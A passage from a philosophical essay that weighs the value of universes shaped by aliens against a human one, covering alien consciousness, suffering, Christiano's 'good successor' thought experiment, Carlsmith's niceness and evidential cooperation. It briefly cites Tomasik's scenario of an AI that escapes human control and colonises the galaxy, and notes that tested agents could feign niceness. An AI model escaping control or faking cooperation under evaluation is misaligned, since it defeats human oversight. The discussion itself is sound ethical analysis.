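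He argues first that powerful optimisation does not require experience. A hypothetical time machine performs a random sequence of actions and checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries another sequence. The history that survives would look like the work of a brilliant planner, with spacecraft, factories and good defences, because histories without those things would rarely end in a universe of paperclips. The machine would produce this history without planning, learning or feeling anything.

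Nobody could build this machine, as Soares says, and its power comes from unlimited retries. The example shows that a process can steer the future without conscious experience, but evolved animals have to do it with small brains and one attempt each. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that "Blockheads", imaginary systems that behave exactly like intelligent creatures but work completely differently, could never evolve, because the obvious way for an animal to act as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. If experience comes with memory, planning and a model of oneself, most technological species probably have it.

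Soares doubts that suffering comes with pain reactions such as flinching. Suppose that people silently tell themselves "I sneezed" after every sneeze, and that this inner remark has great moral importance. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as humans, but those reasons explain only the sneeze. We would have to know why humans make the remark to find out whether dogs make it too. Similarly, an alien might flinch from a flame without whatever follows a flinch in humans.

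He also distrusts the feeling that such a creature must be conscious, because people readily imagine rich inner lives even for stick figures in comics. Empathy is fairly reliable between humans, whose brains and evolutionary histories are similar, but that is no reason to rely on it with aliens.

These are good reasons to be uncertain, but they don't by themselves make it more likely than not that few advanced species are sentient. Soares bases that judgement on partial models of how human consciousness works, which suggest that consciousness was "a fairly contingent coincidence of our evolutionary history". He doesn't set out these models in the essay, so readers can't check them.

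### Brethren and maximisers

Soares classifies aliens by whether they are conscious and by whether they are "brethren" or single-minded maximisers. Brethren are strange creatures whom people would still welcome as fellow inhabitants of the universe. Maximisers would fill space with one worthless pattern, as a paperclip maximiser would. He thinks many more aliens are like brethren than like maximisers, but he is very unsure. The table gives his ranking of the four combinations, along with shares we made up to fit that ranking.

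| | Brethren | Single-minded maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | Most common (56%) | Second (24%) |
| Conscious | Third (14%) | Least common (6%) |

The made-up shares come from assuming that 70% of species are brethren, 20% are conscious, and the two traits are independent. If the traits are independent, unconscious maximisers outnumber conscious brethren only if conscious species are rarer than maximisers. So if Soares is right that maximisers are much rarer than brethren, his ranking holds only if conscious species are also rare, or if consciousness is especially uncommon among brethren.

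For a hedonist, this affects R greatly. Suppose the universe of conscious brethren is worth half as much as the human one and the other three kinds are worth nothing. With the shares in the table, R is 0.07. If 80% of species were conscious instead, conscious brethren would make up 56% of the total and R would be 0.28.

### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober think the sensible starting assumption is that technologically capable aliens are conscious. They call a species "behaviourally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, all defined by behaviour alone, so the term doesn't presuppose experience. They assume that such species arise at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. This figure is cautious, since the median scientific estimate in a survey they cite in another paper was more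 than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that, without evidence to the contrary, we should not assume that humans are among the few species with any experience. Humans would be extraordinarily lucky to be conscious if almost no other species were. They apply the principle of mediocrity to minds, as Riché applied it to civilisations, and name their version after Copernicus.

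A critic could reply that everything is special in some respect, just as any particular five-card hand is unlikely. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that some hands, such as a royal flush, make us suspect the dealer because they stand out for reasons other than their low probability, and that consciousness does too. The critic could also ask why we should compare humans with other sophisticated species instead of, say, everything that contains carbon. Humans are certainly special in that larger group, which includes lumps of coal. But the Copernican rule applies only where we are ignorant, and we already know that coal isn't conscious, so humans' special place in that group isn't evidence about aliens.

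The rule does not imply that most aliens are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel say in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that humans would be strikingly lucky if only 2% of sophisticated species were conscious, but less so if 20% were. If the rule allows 20%, a hedonist could still have a very low R. To support a stronger conclusion, they add a principle of simplicity. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others are not, there should be an important difference between them, such as an inability to learn flexibly or to represent themselves. We should therefore assume that a species is conscious unless we see a deficit like that.

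A selection effect is harder to rule out. Suppose that either 90% of sophisticated species are conscious or only 1% are, and that someone gives odds of 1:3 for the first possibility against the second before considering that humans are conscious. If humanity is a random draw from all sophisticated species, it was 90 times as likely to be conscious in the first case, so the odds become 90:3, or 30:1. But perhaps only conscious beings can notice their own consciousness. They would then notice it however rare it was, so the odds would stay at 1:3.

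Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define an observer by behaviour. An unconscious species that built telescopes would then count as an observer, and humanity could have been such a species. This makes our consciousness informative, but someone who thinks "we" could only have been conscious beings won't accept the definition. The jump from 1:3 to 30:1 therefore overstates the strength of the argument.

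It is also compatible with Soares being right, because a good theory of consciousness should override the default, and his models, if accurate, are that kind of evidence. For people who have not seen those models, the Copernican argument is a reason to put the probability that many advanced species are sentient above 25% to 33%, while still allowing that a large minority, or even a majority, are not.

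### Strange brains on Earth

The variety of animal brains is another reason for expecting conscious aliens. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, before either lineage had a large brain, and their nervous systems still differ. Pober and Schwitzgebel point out that molluscs and vertebrates use overlapping but different sets of signalling molecules. Vertebrate neurons usually have separate fibres for sending and receiving signals, while many mollusc neurons use the same fibres for both.

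If octopuses are sentient and the ancient ancestor they share with humans was not, sentience evolved at least twice. If some insects are also sentient, it may have evolved three times. Repeated evolution in such different brains would make Soares's "contingent coincidence" less likely, and aliens might have become sentient long before they became clever.

Both conditions are uncertain. The common ancestor may already have had simple feelings, in which case sentience arose only once in these animals and we can learn little from them about how often it appears. And researchers infer octopus sentience from behaviour and from similarities in how brains work, the kind of inference Soares warns about. Some theories would strengthen that inference. If flexible learning is enough for consciousness, as one theory that Schwitzgebel and Pober mention might suggest, then any animal that learns like an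 octopus is conscious, and so is almost any species that could invent rockets.

Aliens might also have very different chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel report an estimate of 10⁵⁴ possible sets of amino acids made only from the elements found in ours. Life in clouds of sulphuric acid might use silicon alongside carbon. UC Riverside (2026) gives the example of the five-limbed, rock-like alien in the film *Project Hail Mary*. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that experience just like ours might require neurons just like ours, but they see no reason to think that all experience does. A hedonist could value an alien universe even if its pleasures were unlike any humans have felt.

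Meeting the aliens might not settle whether they are conscious. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) considers octopuses fairly ordinary compared with the full range of possible minds. It suggests that people can make sense of a strange mind by arranging an encounter with it. Someone who spends enough time with an octopus may come to talk about it and treat it as a fellow conscious creature. The paper then describes a hypothetical case in which scientists find an alien agent inside a featureless white cube from the Moon and create a way for people to interact with it. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they are now in the same position with it as with an octopus.

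Soares finds that position inadequate because familiarity with aliens could produce empathy for them whether or not they could feel anything. An observer who judged R by such encounters might overvalue charming aliens and undervalue those who didn't visibly express their joy.

### The rulers and everyone else

R depends on everything in the universe an alien species would create, not only on whether the species itself is conscious. Conscious aliens might want to cover their galaxies with lifeless monuments, and aliens without experience might want a universe of happy creatures.

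Christiano made a related point about AI in a discussion of his 2018 essay. A reader had suggested studying consciousness to estimate how much good experience various futures would contain. Christiano replied that an AI's preferences seem far more important than its experiences. He also doubted that an AI with goals he disliked would create much valuable experience by accident, because nothing would be trying to create it.

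The same is true of aliens whose superintelligence carries out their wishes across billions of galaxies. If the rulers' own lives take up a millionth of the available resources, their happiness, however great, depends on that millionth, while their preferences determine what happens to the rest. The reader objected that there might be nobody in charge, since social and evolutionary pressures could shape the future instead. That is a serious possibility for real civilisations, but R sets it aside.

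Whether the rulers are conscious still affects what they are likely to want. A species that has felt pleasure has an obvious reason to value it. One that hasn't might understand how pleasure works, as humans understand how a bat's sonar works, and still have no wish to produce any.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish powerful agents from the powerless beings those agents might create. Their examples are animals farmed for meat, insects sent to make planets habitable, and digital minds that perform tasks or take part in simulations. If computers can support sentience, digital minds could greatly outnumber the rulers, and the rulers' contentment would then be poor evidence that the universe as a whole was happy.

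An alien CEV might ignore most of these beings. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret notes that proposals like CEV have focused on getting a superintelligence to do what humans would want, and raises the question of sentient non-humans. If a superintelligence extrapolated only the ruling aliens' volition, the aliens' farm animals and digital workers would likewise depend on their rulers' kindness.

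It may also be difficult to tell which of the inhabitants are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober treat machines built to imitate the outward signs of feeling as a special case. A friendly greeting from such a machine is not good evidence of friendliness, because the imitation explains it. Alien space probes would probably have other purposes, such as exploration and self-repair, so the Copernican default could apply to them. Pober would assume that current kinds of computer chip cannot support consciousness until there is reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is more open to the possibility. If a conscious species moved all its minds onto computers, the value of its universe to a hedonist could depend on which philosopher is right.

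### How a universe could be worse than nothing

An unconscious maximiser that filled space with a useless pattern and created no sentient workers would leave its universe worth about 0. A universe is usually worth much less than 0 only if it contains beings who can suffer. Soares therefore expects conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst universes.

Aliens who share some of our concerns could create a better universe than aliens who share none, but they could also create a worse one. Aliens who never think about minds will seldom set out to create happy or miserable ones, while aliens who care about what others feel may want them to feel good, or may want their enemies to feel bad. Suppose an indifferent species creates a universe worth 0, the same as an empty one, while a species that cares about feelings creates a universe worth 0.5 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability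 0.2. The caring species does better on average, at 0.2, but only it could do worse than an empty universe. If the probability of the bad outcome rose to one third, its average would fall to 0.

Soares guesses that overlap between alien and human values does more good than harm, and that species both sentient and sadistic are fairly rare. But he notes that humans are a precedent for both traits, and that it is hard to be confident with a sample of one. He also distinguishes a universe worse than nothing from one that systematically realises the opposite of everything humans value. A single cruel custom could make an alien universe worse than nothing without making it close to the opposite of what humans value.

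Mass suffering doesn't require cruelty either. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out, people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, and the harm to animals was a side effect. An alien superintelligence might use pain to train billions of digital workers because it was efficient. The number of victims would depend partly on what suffering requires. Indifferent rulers could cause it almost everywhere without noticing if very simple processes can suffer, but there may be far fewer victims if suffering takes a complex model of oneself.

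### The asymmetry argument

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a general reason to expect more good than bad from powerful future agents. They compare what those agents would want for the world with what someone judging the future would want on reflection. The two sets of preferences are "parallel" if they agree, "anti-parallel" if the agents value exactly what the judge considers bad, and "orthogonal" if each cares about things to which the other is indifferent.

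Preferences that drift at random are much more likely to become unrelated to the judge's than exactly opposite, because there are vastly more ways to be different than to be opposite. Moral reflection might bring some agents closer to the judge, and the two authors see no similar force that would push them towards the exact opposite. So the universe should contain more of what the judge likes than of what the judge hates.

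Minds designed for bliss might produce far more happiness from the same resources than ordinary workers produce misery, because the workers would be designed for productivity. Suppose 99% of energy went to workers who suffered one unit for each unit of energy they used, and 1% went to minds that enjoyed 1,000 units for each unit they used. The total would still be positive, at 10 − 0.99, or about 9 units of happiness per unit of energy.

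Random drift is a poor model of how evolution produces values, though. A species can do terrible harm if it enjoys just one thing that hurts others, and natural selection could easily favour revenge or pleasure in a rival's pain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that some humans have sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences, but think most human preferences about others are positive. Whether the same is true of most aliens depends on how widely they extend sympathy, and there is little evidence about that.

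Side effects are a bigger problem than deliberate cruelty. Suppose a species spends 10% of its resources on things the judge values, 1% on deliberate cruelty and 89% on projects that don't interest the judge. Each unit of resources produces one unit of good if spent on things the judge values and one unit of bad if spent on cruelty. If the other projects cause 0.05 units of suffering per unit of resources, they add 0.0445 units of bad. The total is 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.0445, or about 0.05, and accidental harm makes up about four fifths of the suffering. A judge who gave suffering twice as much weight as happiness would put the total slightly below zero.

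The asymmetry argument makes it unlikely that most alien species would aim at misery, but it can't establish that R is positive without an estimate of what they would do by accident.

Suffering might also outweigh happiness in a universe shaped by human CEV. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled something like present-day civilisation spreading through space with its farmed and wild animals. Total welfare was positive when they weighted animals by their number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much under the first method but a thousandth as much under the second, so the suffering of the many small animals that die young can outweigh human happiness. Human CEV might free these animals from suffering or never take them into space. If it did neither, some hedonists would assign the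 human universe a negative value.

### Judging mainly by suffering

Some people think that preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. In the extreme case, only suffering counts, so no universe is better than an empty one, and any universe with suffering in it is worse.

The ratio R is useless to such a judge. Suppose the human universe contains 10 units of suffering and the alien one contains none. R is then 0 / −10 = 0, which makes the alien universe look worthless even though it is the better one. If the alien universe instead contains 100 units, R is −100 / −10 = 10, which makes it look ten times as good as the human one although it contains ten times as much suffering. The judge has to compare the amounts of suffering directly.

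Whether it would be better for aliens to be sentient can depend on how one weighs happiness against suffering. A hedonist would be sorry to learn that most species feel nothing, because the universes they shaped would probably contain much less happiness. Someone who counted only suffering might be relieved. On this view, unfeeling crystals that created no other minds would be better inheritors of the universe than humans, however wonderful most human lives became.

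A universe ruled by beings that feel nothing could still contain suffering. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik expects that an AI that escaped human control would colonise the galaxy to achieve its own goals, and would not necessarily care about preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. Aliens without sympathy could be just as dangerous. Someone concerned mainly with suffering would want to know whether the aliens' projects required sentient workers, how those workers learned, and whether anyone with power cared about them.

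This could still favour humans if human reflection leads to compassion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that people who expect human expansion into space to do more harm than good should expect an alien or animal civilisation to do even worse. They reason that the values people would reach on reflection probably depend partly on human brains and culture, so another civilisation would share fewer of them. But for someone worried about suffering, a civilisation that shares fewer of our values is not always worse. If humans would spread wild animals across the galaxies and the aliens would build only lifeless sculptures, the aliens would do less harm because their values differed from ours.

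A universe that no civilisation colonised might still contain suffering, because other creatures could evolve there or already be living in pain. A compassionate civilisation could look for them and help, so even someone who cared only about reducing suffering might prefer that it spread.

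## Reasons to give weight to what aliens want

An alien universe can be valuable because it contains things the judge already cares about, such as happiness or friendship. A judge might also want aliens to get what they want because they want it, or because she hopes distant aliens will do the same for her. Christiano relied on both ideas in his 2018 essay.

Christiano was trying to work out which AI systems with goals of their own would be "good successors". He would rather give a good successor control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want. If extinction leaves an empty universe and nothing elsewhere matters, the gamble is worth 90% as much as the human universe, so a good successor's universe must be worth at least that much. Christiano thought a civilisation of evolved aliens might qualify, though some of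 his reasons have little to do with how good the aliens' universe would be.

### Handing the world to a simulated civilisation

Christiano describes a deliberately implausible way to build an AI. Programmers simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation. Shortly before the simulated creatures reach our stage of development, the programmers show them the real world and hand over control. The creatures would run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so they could soon overtake us. They would also be safe from ecological collapse, and any AI they built would not think much faster than they did.

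His simplest reason for considering this is the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty, who can do little for him in return, largely because he would want their help if their situations were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens and would hesitate to let the people of Earth benefit by harming the people of Alpha Centauri. Humans got here first, which is the only reason they have power over a species they could simulate. If using that power to keep control meant a serious risk of extinction, he thinks a "good cosmic citizen" might let the aliens have the universe.

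This reasoning is most persuasive if the aliens are drawn from the same range of possible civilisations as humans, because we could then just as easily have been the ones in the simulation. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on the essay, compares this kind of reasoning to choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society one will occupy. Updateless decision theory has a similar effect, because under it agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their own situation.

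Suppose humans and the simulated species each value a universe run by their own kind at 1 and a universe run by the other at 0.1. The gamble is then worth 0.9 to humans and 0.09 to the aliens, while handing over control is worth 0.1 to humans and 1 to the aliens. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to either species would choose the handover, because she would expect 0.55 from it and 0.495 from the gamble. Humans who know they are human lose 0.8 by making the same choice. The veil of ignorance gives them a reason to hand over control, but the alien universe is still worth only 0.1 by their standards.

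If every civilisation followed the plan, each would give up its home and receive a new one from another civilisation that had simulated it. Christiano thinks everyone would be better off with this shuffle than with a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations could exploit the plan by keeping their own worlds and also accepting new ones. He would therefore test the simulated species and release it only if it would also give control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction. If one civilisation in ten passed the test, the programmers would need about ten attempts.

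People also have a selfish reason to take part in the test. We may be the simulated civilisation ourselves, and if we are, trying to release our own simulated aliens might get us out. Christiano thinks this should appeal even to people who care only about what their choices cause.

He calls the plan "completely insane" and a hopelessly difficult way to make an AI. Rerunning evolution could also be cruel, since it might create enormous numbers of animals that suffer. Even if the plan worked, he would strongly prefer an AI that does what humans want, because people could then keep thinking before they made any irreversible decision.

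The simulation would not have to copy Earth exactly. Christiano doubts that it matters much morally if the planets are 10% smaller, or if a smaller population evolves over more generations, though he says his intuitions about this are weak. The number of generations could matter more than he suggests, because if Soares is right that human kindness survived partly because natural selection had too little time to remove it, a simulation with many more generations might produce a less kind species.

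### Would the next civilisation choose well?

A species willing to cooperate can still be a bad choice. In the essay's comment thread, one reader imagined a civilisation that would hand control to anybody. Releasing it would be no better than releasing a random civilisation. We would therefore need to know whether the aliens would check their successors, and whether those successors would check theirs.

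The reader suggested thinking of this as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each civilisation is a state. It may pass control to another civilisation, or the process may end there, for example because the civilisation dies out or builds an AI that does what it wants. Let gᵢ be the probability of eventually reaching a good outcome once civilisation i has control. Then

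gᵢ = sᵢ + Σ pᵢⱼgⱼ

where sᵢ is the probability that civilisation i reaches a good outcome by itself and pᵢⱼ is the probability that it passes control to civilisation j.

Take three civilisations, A, B and C. A has a 20% chance of a good outcome by itself, a 20% chance of a bad one and a 60% chance of passing control to B. B has the same chances but passes control to C. C never passes control to anyone and has a 60% chance of a good outcome. Working backwards:

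- C's chance of leading to a good outcome is 0.6.
- B's is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56.
- A's is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.536.

If C instead always gives control to a random civilisation with only a 5% chance of a good outcome, C's chance falls to 0.05, B's to 0.23 and A's to about 0.34. B itself hasn't changed, and might do just as well on a test of kindness. But if A could get a 40% chance of a good outcome by building its own AI, it should release B in the original case and not in this one.

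Christiano replied that we would not need complicated machinery. We could watch the aliens, estimate the probability that they would run a similar scheme themselves, and release them with that probability. The reader doubted it would be so easy. A civilisation needs more computing power than any it simulates perfectly, so exact simulation only allows it to pass control to smaller ones. Without exact simulation, it has to predict what the aliens would do, and understanding an alien society that well might be as hard as getting an AI to do what humans want.

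Christiano thought that anyone who could rerun evolution would also have the resources to put the aliens in many versions of the decision and ask some of them to explain what mattered. Making the aliens believe they had seen the result of a huge computation might be enough to show how they would react to it, and would take far less computing than running the computation itself. He expected the hard part to be creating the civilisation.

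The reader also proposed looking for an easily recognised group of civilisations that mostly passed control to one another and included enough members capable of reaching a good outcome. This would avoid simulating each civilisation in detail, but the reader doubted it was the best strategy.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* points out that aliens who suspected a test could also pretend to be nice. Even if they passed honestly, we might learn little about R, because a species could willingly share control with aliens and still fill its own galaxies with something humans would find worthless.

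### Are the aliens acceptable only if they resemble us?

Another reader accused Christiano of tacitly relying on human values. The reader argued that if we would rather give the universe to these aliens than take a 10% risk of extinction, we must be hoping that they want roughly what we want. In that case, their values are aligned with ours, even though nobody designed them to be.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned in this sense even if the operator prefers oranges. Aliens who happened to share all our values would not be aligned, because they would pursue their own wishes rather than ours. The critic accepted the clarification but thought an AI's moral worth would still depend on what it did.

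The critic is right about R if the judge uses human standards, but what humans would value on reflection can be quite general. As the critic pointed out, we can value someone else's pleasure in an activity we would not enjoy, or their love for people we do not love.

A third reader suggested asking whether we could imagine wanting what the aliens want if only inessential facts about us were different. I might easily imagine loving the smell of ammonia if I had a different nose, but it is much harder to imagine enjoying torture without changing something essential about me. The reader admitted having no good account of which facts are essential, and changing which facts count as essential could change which aliens would be acceptable.

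The veil of ignorance argument does not require humans and aliens to share values. Suppose each put no value on the other's universe, so that R was 0. Someone behind the veil would expect 0.45 from the gamble and 0.5 from the handover, and would still choose the handover.

### Does niceness mean giving aliens everything?

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares strict utilitarians to Clippy, a paperclip maximiser that would take people apart to use their atoms. In theory, utilitarians with enough power would do the same if they could use the atoms to make more happiness. Carlsmith thinks most humans are nicer than that, because they respond directly to what others want. If aliens want to stay alive, that in itself gives us a reason not to kill them.

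He illustrates this with an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens. The aliens practise something like factory farming, and Fridman wants their society to change, but he eventually agrees that he would not slaughter them all to escape. Fridman gives some weight to what the aliens want, although he objects to how they live.

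Carlsmith recommends a limited kind of niceness towards aliens. We should not kill or enslave them, and we should help them on their own terms when that takes little sacrifice. He hopes we can become creatures that aliens would not be afraid to create. But he doesn't think other people's preferences are all that matters. That view would require us to help sadists and paperclip maximisers get what they want, and it is hard to apply to people who do not yet exist.

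Carlsmith's main example is an imaginary group of humans who love paperclips. They are honest, kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on warehouses full of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then imagines that they become the most powerful group through hard work and fair trade. They still respect everyone's rights, and everyone else keeps more than enough space to live as they like, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

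Carlsmith would still regard turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips as a "catastrophic waste of potential". The group's good behaviour gives us reason to tolerate them and not take their property, but it does not make paperclips more valuable, so R could still be very low.

Niceness as Carlsmith describes it supports giving aliens a fair share more than giving them everything. He thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip makers who caused no suffering, Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Giving the same creatures billions of unclaimed galaxies would be a different matter. Carlsmith compares competition for those galaxies to two countries racing to settle empty land. He points out that distant galaxies do not really belong to humans, and that neither humans nor aliens would be stealing from the other by reaching them first.

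Suppose the judge values human use of the galaxies in proportion to the share humans get. She also cares about the aliens' wishes, but the first galaxies they receive matter more than later ones. If the aliens' share is s, the total value is

(1 − s) + 0.2√s

The total value is highest, at 1.01, when the aliens get 1% of the galaxies. It is 1 if they get nothing and only 0.2 if they get everything. This judge has a good reason to give the aliens some galaxies but would lose most of the value by giving them all of the galaxies.

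Her concern for aliens raises R from 0 to about 0.2 in this example. It also makes a human universe that shares with aliens slightly better than one that does not. If human CEV is nice, it may already include most of what a nice person would recommend.

Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to CEV. If we already shared the world with AI systems whose interests mattered morally, he thinks they should plausibly have a say in which volitions a superintelligence extrapolates. Excluding them only because they are not human would be speciesist. The same argument could give neighbouring aliens a say, but R concerns a case in which only their volition counts.

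He is also unusually open to being nice to agents that may not be sentient. Aliens might examine our minds, find that we lack some feature they consider essential, and conclude that we do not matter. We would want them to be cautious, so perhaps we should be cautious too. Anyone who agrees has some reason to value the success of non-sentient aliens.

Respecting everyone's rights does not guarantee a good universe. Carlsmith notes that love, joy and consciousness could disappear from a perfectly tolerant future if nobody with enough power cared about keeping them.

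### How evidential cooperation works

Evidential cooperation gives people a reason to help aliens even if they don't value the aliens' success for its own sake. Suppose you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of yourself, and the two of you cannot communicate. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because your minds are so similar, you will probably make the same choice, so deciding to cooperate is good evidence that your near-copy will cooperate too.

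In a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons as you do, causal decision theory recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't cause theirs. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would lead you to expect the best outcome, which here is cooperating, because your choice is evidence of theirs. If the universe is large enough, distant civilisations contain many people who reason somewhat as we do. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld used this idea to argue for cooperating with people and aliens we will never meet, an argument now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

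Lukas Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, gives an example with two rival factions:

1. On Earth, a supporter of faction A can spend her time fighting faction B, or working on something both factions want, such as preventing extinction.
2. On a distant planet, a supporter of faction B faces the same choice in reverse and thinks about it in a similar way.
3. If the supporter on Earth works for the common good, faction A loses a little influence here. But her choice is evidence that the distant supporter of faction B will do the same, which leaves faction A with more influence there.
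4. Both factions also benefit from the work on each planet that they both want.

Aliens with different values can gain in the same way. Suppose two civilisations each control one region and care about what happens in both. If a civilisation acts alone, its region is worth 1 to itself and 0.1 to the other. If it compromises, its region is worth 0.8 to each. For example, if one species loves puzzles and the other loves friendship, both might be fairly happy with a galaxy full of friends who solve puzzles together. The table shows how much we get from the two regions.

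| | They act alone | They compromise |
|---|---|---|
| We act alone | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| We compromise | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

If both sides compromise, each gets 1.6 instead of 1.1. But whatever the aliens do, we get 0.2 more by acting alone, so a causal decision theorist would not compromise. An evidential decision theorist would ask how much more likely the aliens are to compromise if we do. Their compromise is worth 0.7 to us, so compromising is worthwhile if it raises the probability that they do too by more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percentage points.

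Our choice may be much weaker evidence than that about real aliens. In a large universe, it is also evidence about what many civilisations with our own values will do, and each of them loses as much as we do by compromising. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs like the one above, and that if we decide to compromise, we expect 20 more civilisations with our values to compromise and 10 more with the other values. By our standards, the first group loses 20 × 0.2 = 4 and the second adds 10 × 0.7 = 7, so compromising is still better.

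If both effects were a hundred times smaller, the ratio of gains to losses would be the same. With enough civilisations, our own sacrifice would be too small to matter. Whether the gains exceed the losses depends on how much evidence our choice gives about civilisations with different values, relative to those that share ours. In this example, the evidence about the first group has to be more than two sevenths as strong as the evidence about the second.

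### How much weight should evolved aliens get?

Finnveden thinks our choices are probably better evidence about evolved aliens than about distant AI systems whose goals differ from their creators'. Evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours and face more similar decisions, including what kind of AI to build. He would still be surprised if evidential cooperation justified giving the values of random aliens more than half as much weight as our own.

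Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* separates this weight from any value we place on aliens' success for its own sake. Let f be the average overlap between our values and those of a random civilisation, where 1 means complete overlap. Let a be the average evidence our choice gives us about other civilisations, weighted by how far their values overlap with ours, and let b be the same average weighted by how far their values differ from ours.

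In his model, each civilisation can give its own values a benefit of x units or give a random civilisation's values a benefit of 1 unit. Let vᵢ be the overlap between civilisation i's values and ours, and cᵢ the evidence our choice gives us about what it will do. If we help ourselves, we value the result at Σ cᵢvᵢx. If we help a random civilisation, we value it at Σ cᵢf. The two are equal when

x = f Σ cᵢ / Σ cᵢvᵢ = f + (1 − f) × b/a

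This is how much weight we should give a random civilisation's values compared with our own. The f comes from caring about what the aliens achieve, and the rest comes from cooperation.

Finnveden estimates f by imagining his own values after reflection. He gives a one-third chance that they will be fairly simple, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible. In that case, perhaps a third of evolved civilisations that care about the whole universe would share them. If his values are complex, he guesses that he would value benefits to those civilisations about 10% as much as benefits to his own values. This gives an f of about 0.18. He guesses that b/a is one third, but feels "pretty clueless" about it.

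These figures give a total weight of about 0.45, roughly two and a half times the weight without cooperation. Finnveden expects that after more thought he would put the increase between 1.5 and 10 times. The argument raises the weight less for someone who already cares a lot about aliens. If f is 0.6 and b/a is still one third, the weight rises only from 0.6 to 0.73, but if f is 0.01, it rises from 0.01 to 0.34.

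Aliens who care only about their own planet do not count in this calculation, because they have no reason to cooperate for the sake of distant events. Our choice is therefore not evidence about what they would do for us.

Evidential cooperation gives extra weight to values that are especially common. Finnveden suggests that many more aliens might share our dislike of suffering than our idea of a wonderful future. Suppose ten times as many do, but our choices give us half as much evidence about each of them. Evidential cooperation would then multiply the value of reducing suffering, relative to creating the future we want, by five.

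### Counting the same intuition twice

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, worried that we would count one intuition twice if we both valued aliens directly and cooperated with them for decision-theoretic reasons. The golden rule might appeal to us because cooperating is a good policy. If we also took its appeal as evidence that we value aliens for their own sake, we would be too generous to them.

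Finnveden's formula shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose a judge sets f at 0.2, but half of that comes from a vague feeling that she should cooperate with aliens. With b/a at one third, she gives aliens a weight of about 0.47. Correcting f to 0.1 would lower the weight to 0.4. The error in R would be proportionally much larger, because R measures something close to f, and she has doubled f.

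Christiano replied that the golden rule appeals to him before he separates questions about values from questions about decisions. If he learned that decision theory explained this appeal, he would treat the appeal as weaker evidence about his values, though he might accept some double counting. People also make sacrifices for farm animals, which cannot knowingly reciprocate. This suggests that their concern for others is not just a disguised form of cooperation, whatever its evolutionary origins.

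### Doubts about evidential cooperation

The argument depends on rejecting or at least doubting causal decision theory. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to show why people might doubt it. You choose between two bets on whether the past state of the world causes you to take Bet 2. If it does, Bet 1 pays $10 and Bet 2 pays $1. If it doesn't, you lose $1 on Bet 1 and $10 on Bet 2.

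Ahmed thinks causal decision theory must recommend Bet 1, because you cannot change the past and Bet 1 is $9 better whatever the past was like. But anyone who takes Bet 1 can expect to lose $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 can expect to win $1. One reader of the FAQ saw no problem for causal decision theory, because choosing Bet 2 seemed to make the statement true.

Evidential decision theory has difficult cases too. In one, smoking does not cause cancer, but a medical condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Avoiding cigarettes would seem to be good evidence that you are healthy, although it would not protect you. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that once you notice your desire to smoke, your choice is no further evidence of whether you have the condition.

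The argument from evidential cooperation might be weaker if we already know how people tend to respond to arguments for cooperating, because our own decision may then be very little evidence of what aliens decide. Their circumstances would also have to be similar enough to ours for our decision to be evidence of theirs.

Our choice might also be much stronger evidence about what civilisations with our values choose than about what others choose. Finnveden sees reasons for and against this. The argument for evidential cooperation is much the same whatever someone values, so their values may make little difference to how they respond to it. But our choice may be the strongest evidence about those who resemble us in many ways, and sharing our values may be one of those ways. For humans who disagree about whether to focus on happiness or suffering, he estimates that a person's choice provides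 at least 10% as much evidence about the other side's choices as about their own side's. He has less basis for an estimate about aliens.

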